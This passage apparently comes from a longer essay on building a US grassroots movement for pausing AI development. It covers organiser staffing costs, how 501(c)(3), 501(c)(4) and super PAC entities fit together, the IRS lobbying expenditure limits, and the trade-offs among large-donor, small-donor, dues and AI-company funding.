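The budget of a snowflake organisation depends mainly on how many volunteer leaders one organiser can coach. The table assumes one leader per House district, eight leaders per organiser, $110,000 a year for each organiser including benefits and travel, and 40% of leaders quitting each year. These figures are guesses, though eight leaders is about as many as one organiser can call every week and also visit.

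| | All 435 districts | 80 priority districts |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | 55 | 10 |
| Cost per year | $6.05 million | $1.1 million |
| New leaders to train each year | 174 | 32 |

The 55 organisers would need managers. At the same ratio of one to eight, that adds seven people and brings the cost to about $6.8 million. If an organiser can coach only five leaders, the campaign needs 87 organisers and $9.6 million, not counting managers.

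By this standard PauseAI US is badly short of staff. Fifty groups would need seven organisers, costing $770,000 a year in total. PauseAI US says that an appeal that raised $100,000 covered more than a third of its 2025 costs, so its budget that year was below $300,000. Either the group leaders need much less help than the table assumes, or many of them are not getting the help they need. The number of groups has grown since then, and the budget may have grown too.

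A network with one leader per district is also very thin. At the Sierra Club's ratio, each district would have about 40 leaders, and paying organisers to coach them all directly would cost around $240 million a year. A snowflake avoids this cost by having volunteers coach other volunteers. If the district leader coaches five people and each of them coaches seven more, the district has 41 leaders and the payroll stays the same.

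The model tends to fail at those extra layers. With 40% annual turnover, the chance that a team leader's coach and the district leader above the coach both stay for a year is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6). Most teams would therefore lose at least one of the two each year, and the organiser has to find a replacement before the teams drift away. This is a reason to train two people for each important post, even though it doubles the work.

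A campaign for a bill in the next Congress should start with the 80 districts, most of them chosen from states with undecided Republican senators. Nebraska and Utah have seven districts in total, so one organiser could coach a leader in each district. The 16 organisers in a fifty-person office could cover 128 districts, so they could also cover committee members' districts.

### How the legal forms fit together

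Most American advocacy groups that work on both laws and elections consist of two or three legal entities. A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the tax code, is a charity. A 501(c)(4) is a non-profit that is allowed to put most of its effort into changing the law.

| | 501(c)(3) | 501(c)(4) | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can donors deduct gifts from taxable income? | Yes | No | No |
| Lobbying | Within limits | No limit | Not its purpose |
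| Supporting or opposing candidates | Forbidden | Allowed, but not as its main activity | No limit, without coordination |
| Must it publish donors' names? | Generally no | Generally no | Yes |

A rich donor who saves 35 cents in tax on every deductible dollar can give a charity $1 million at an after-tax cost of $650,000. For the same cost, a 501(c)(4) would receive only $650,000. Groups therefore do as much work as they legally can through the charity and save their 501(c)(4) money for what the charity may not do.

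Humans in Control's 501(c)(3) pays for public education, volunteer training and chapters, while its 501(c)(4) pays for work aimed at candidates. A 501(c)(3) may publish every candidate's answers to fair questions on a broad range of issues, but grading politicians on AI alone, as the National Rifle Association does on guns, belongs in the 501(c)(4).

The bodies can share an office and staff if each pays its share. An organiser who spends Monday to Thursday training chapter leaders and Friday preparing volunteers to press a candidate would charge four days to the charity and one to the 501(c)(4). The charity may also give the 501(c)(4) a grant, but none of the money may be spent on elections. The grant counts towards the charity's lobbying limit unless its terms restrict the money to charitable work.

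A 501(c)(4) such as Public First Action can give money to a super PAC. The super PAC then has to publish the group's name, but usually not the names of the group's donors.

PauseAI US is a charity, so it can't tell its 50 groups to campaign against a senator who blocks a bill. Its volunteers can do so in their own time and under their own names. The organisation needs a separate legal entity to run such a campaign.

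### The lobbying limit

A charity may lobby as long as lobbying is not a "substantial part" of its activities, a phrase that the law doesn't define. Since 1976, most charities other than churches have been able to choose a clearer rule, the expenditure test, by sending a short form to the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority. The charity may then spend on lobbying:

- 20% of the first $500,000 of its spending on charitable purposes
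- 15% of the next $500,000
- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of the rest, up to a total lobbying limit of $1 million

A charity that spends $5 million may therefore spend $400,000 of it on lobbying ($100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $175,000). At most a quarter of that, $100,000, may go on grassroots lobbying. The tax rules define this more narrowly than organisers do, as urging the general public to contact legislators about specific legislation. A charity that exceeds either limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if its spending averages more than 50% over either limit across four years.

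The $100,000 wouldn't pay for even one full-time organiser to ask the public to call about the FRONTIER Act. Small groups have even lower limits. A charity the size of PauseAI US in 2025 could spend just under $60,000 on lobbying, including just under $15,000 on grassroots lobbying.

But the rules favour a movement with members over one that buys advertisements. When a charity asks its own members to call their senators, the cost counts as direct lobbying, which has the larger allowance. Anyone who gives more than a token amount of money or time counts as a member, so an active volunteer qualifies, but someone who once signed a petition probably doesn't. Only the charity's own spending counts. If 500 unpaid volunteers spend a Saturday meeting congressional staff, the charity counts the cost of organising the trip but not the value of their time.

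Much of an organiser's work isn't lobbying. She can teach people how AI models work, train them to run meetings and explain committee markups without taking a position on any bill. The lobbying limit covers only legislation, so asking a senator to vote for the Sanders–Casar ban counts towards it, but asking a president for executive action doesn't. A treaty becomes legislation for this purpose once the president's representatives start to negotiate it, so a general call for an international pause doesn't count for now.

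Humans in Control's charity has chosen the expenditure test and tracks any lobbying by its student chapters. A new movement should do the same from its first day. It should also set up the 501(c)(4) early, because a bill can reach a committee vote faster than the movement can open a second organisation and find donors for it.

### Who pays

Non-profits file their annual returns many months after the year they cover. Humans in Control is too new to have filed one, and its first will be due in May 2027 if it uses the calendar year. The most recent figures for groups of this kind come from their own fundraising appeals, where they have a reason to make the need look urgent.

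| Source | Example | Stability | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large donors | The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder | Poor, unless the gift covers several years | Depends on how many there are |
| Small donors | $100,000 from one PauseAI US appeal | Rises and falls with the news | High |
| Dues | More than 100 paying members in France | Good while members renew | High, but leaders must please members |
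| AI companies and their staff | $40 million from Anthropic to Public First Action | Depends on company policy and share prices | Low for company gifts, disputed for staff |

Large donors are the only realistic way to begin, because a new group doesn't have thousands of members to fund it. A foundation can pay for ten organisers with one decision, but it can stop just as easily, as the Center for AI Policy found. Losing funding harms organising more than research, because volunteers may never come back once their organiser stops calling, whereas finished papers remain available.

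Small donors rarely all leave at once, but they give little. PauseAI US tried to raise $10,000 for software to help supporters call Congress and to count the calls. Its fundraising page showed $6,375 from nine supporters, or about $700 each on average, so even this small sum came from people who could give more than most.

Dues could eventually pay for a movement on a useful scale. At $10 a month, paying ten organisers would take about 9,200 members, or 115 in each of the 80 districts. Paying for organisers in all 435 districts would take about 50,000, which is less than a third of the names on ControlAI's mailing list. Nobody knows how many of those people would pay, but the share will be far lower than a third if all they get in return is an email. Dues also make a group listen to its members, who may want it to spend more time on data centres.

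Company money is the largest source of funding and the hardest to defend. At the end of June, Axios put Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action at $20 million; later reports put them at $40 million. Even the lower sum would pay for 55 organisers for more than three years. But a volunteer who tells a Republican senator that she speaks for her neighbours will have trouble explaining why an AI company pays her organiser.

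Gifts from individual employees are harder to judge. Humans in Control accepts money from people who work at frontier AI companies but not from founders or top executives. This excludes the people who set company policy but lets researchers who are worried about their own employer donate. But job titles are a poor guide to conflicts of interest, since an early engineer may own more shares than a recently hired executive. A limit on the total from all AI company staff, say a tenth of the budget, would address this better.

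Secrecy makes the suspicion worse. Formosa Deportiva reports that Pull the Plug, the British group that helped organise February's march in London, has about 300 members and an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry. Because the backer is anonymous, critics can suggest any motive and the members can't prove them wrong, even if the backer is sincere.

A new group could reasonably start with three-year commitments from several large donors and ask every chapter to collect dues from its first meeting. It should also limit how much any one donor can give. If the largest donor covers a quarter of a $1.1 million organising budget and then leaves, the group loses two or three of its ten organisers and must reassign about 20 volunteer leaders to the rest. If that donor covers four-fifths, the group loses eight organisers, which leaves 64 leaders without one.
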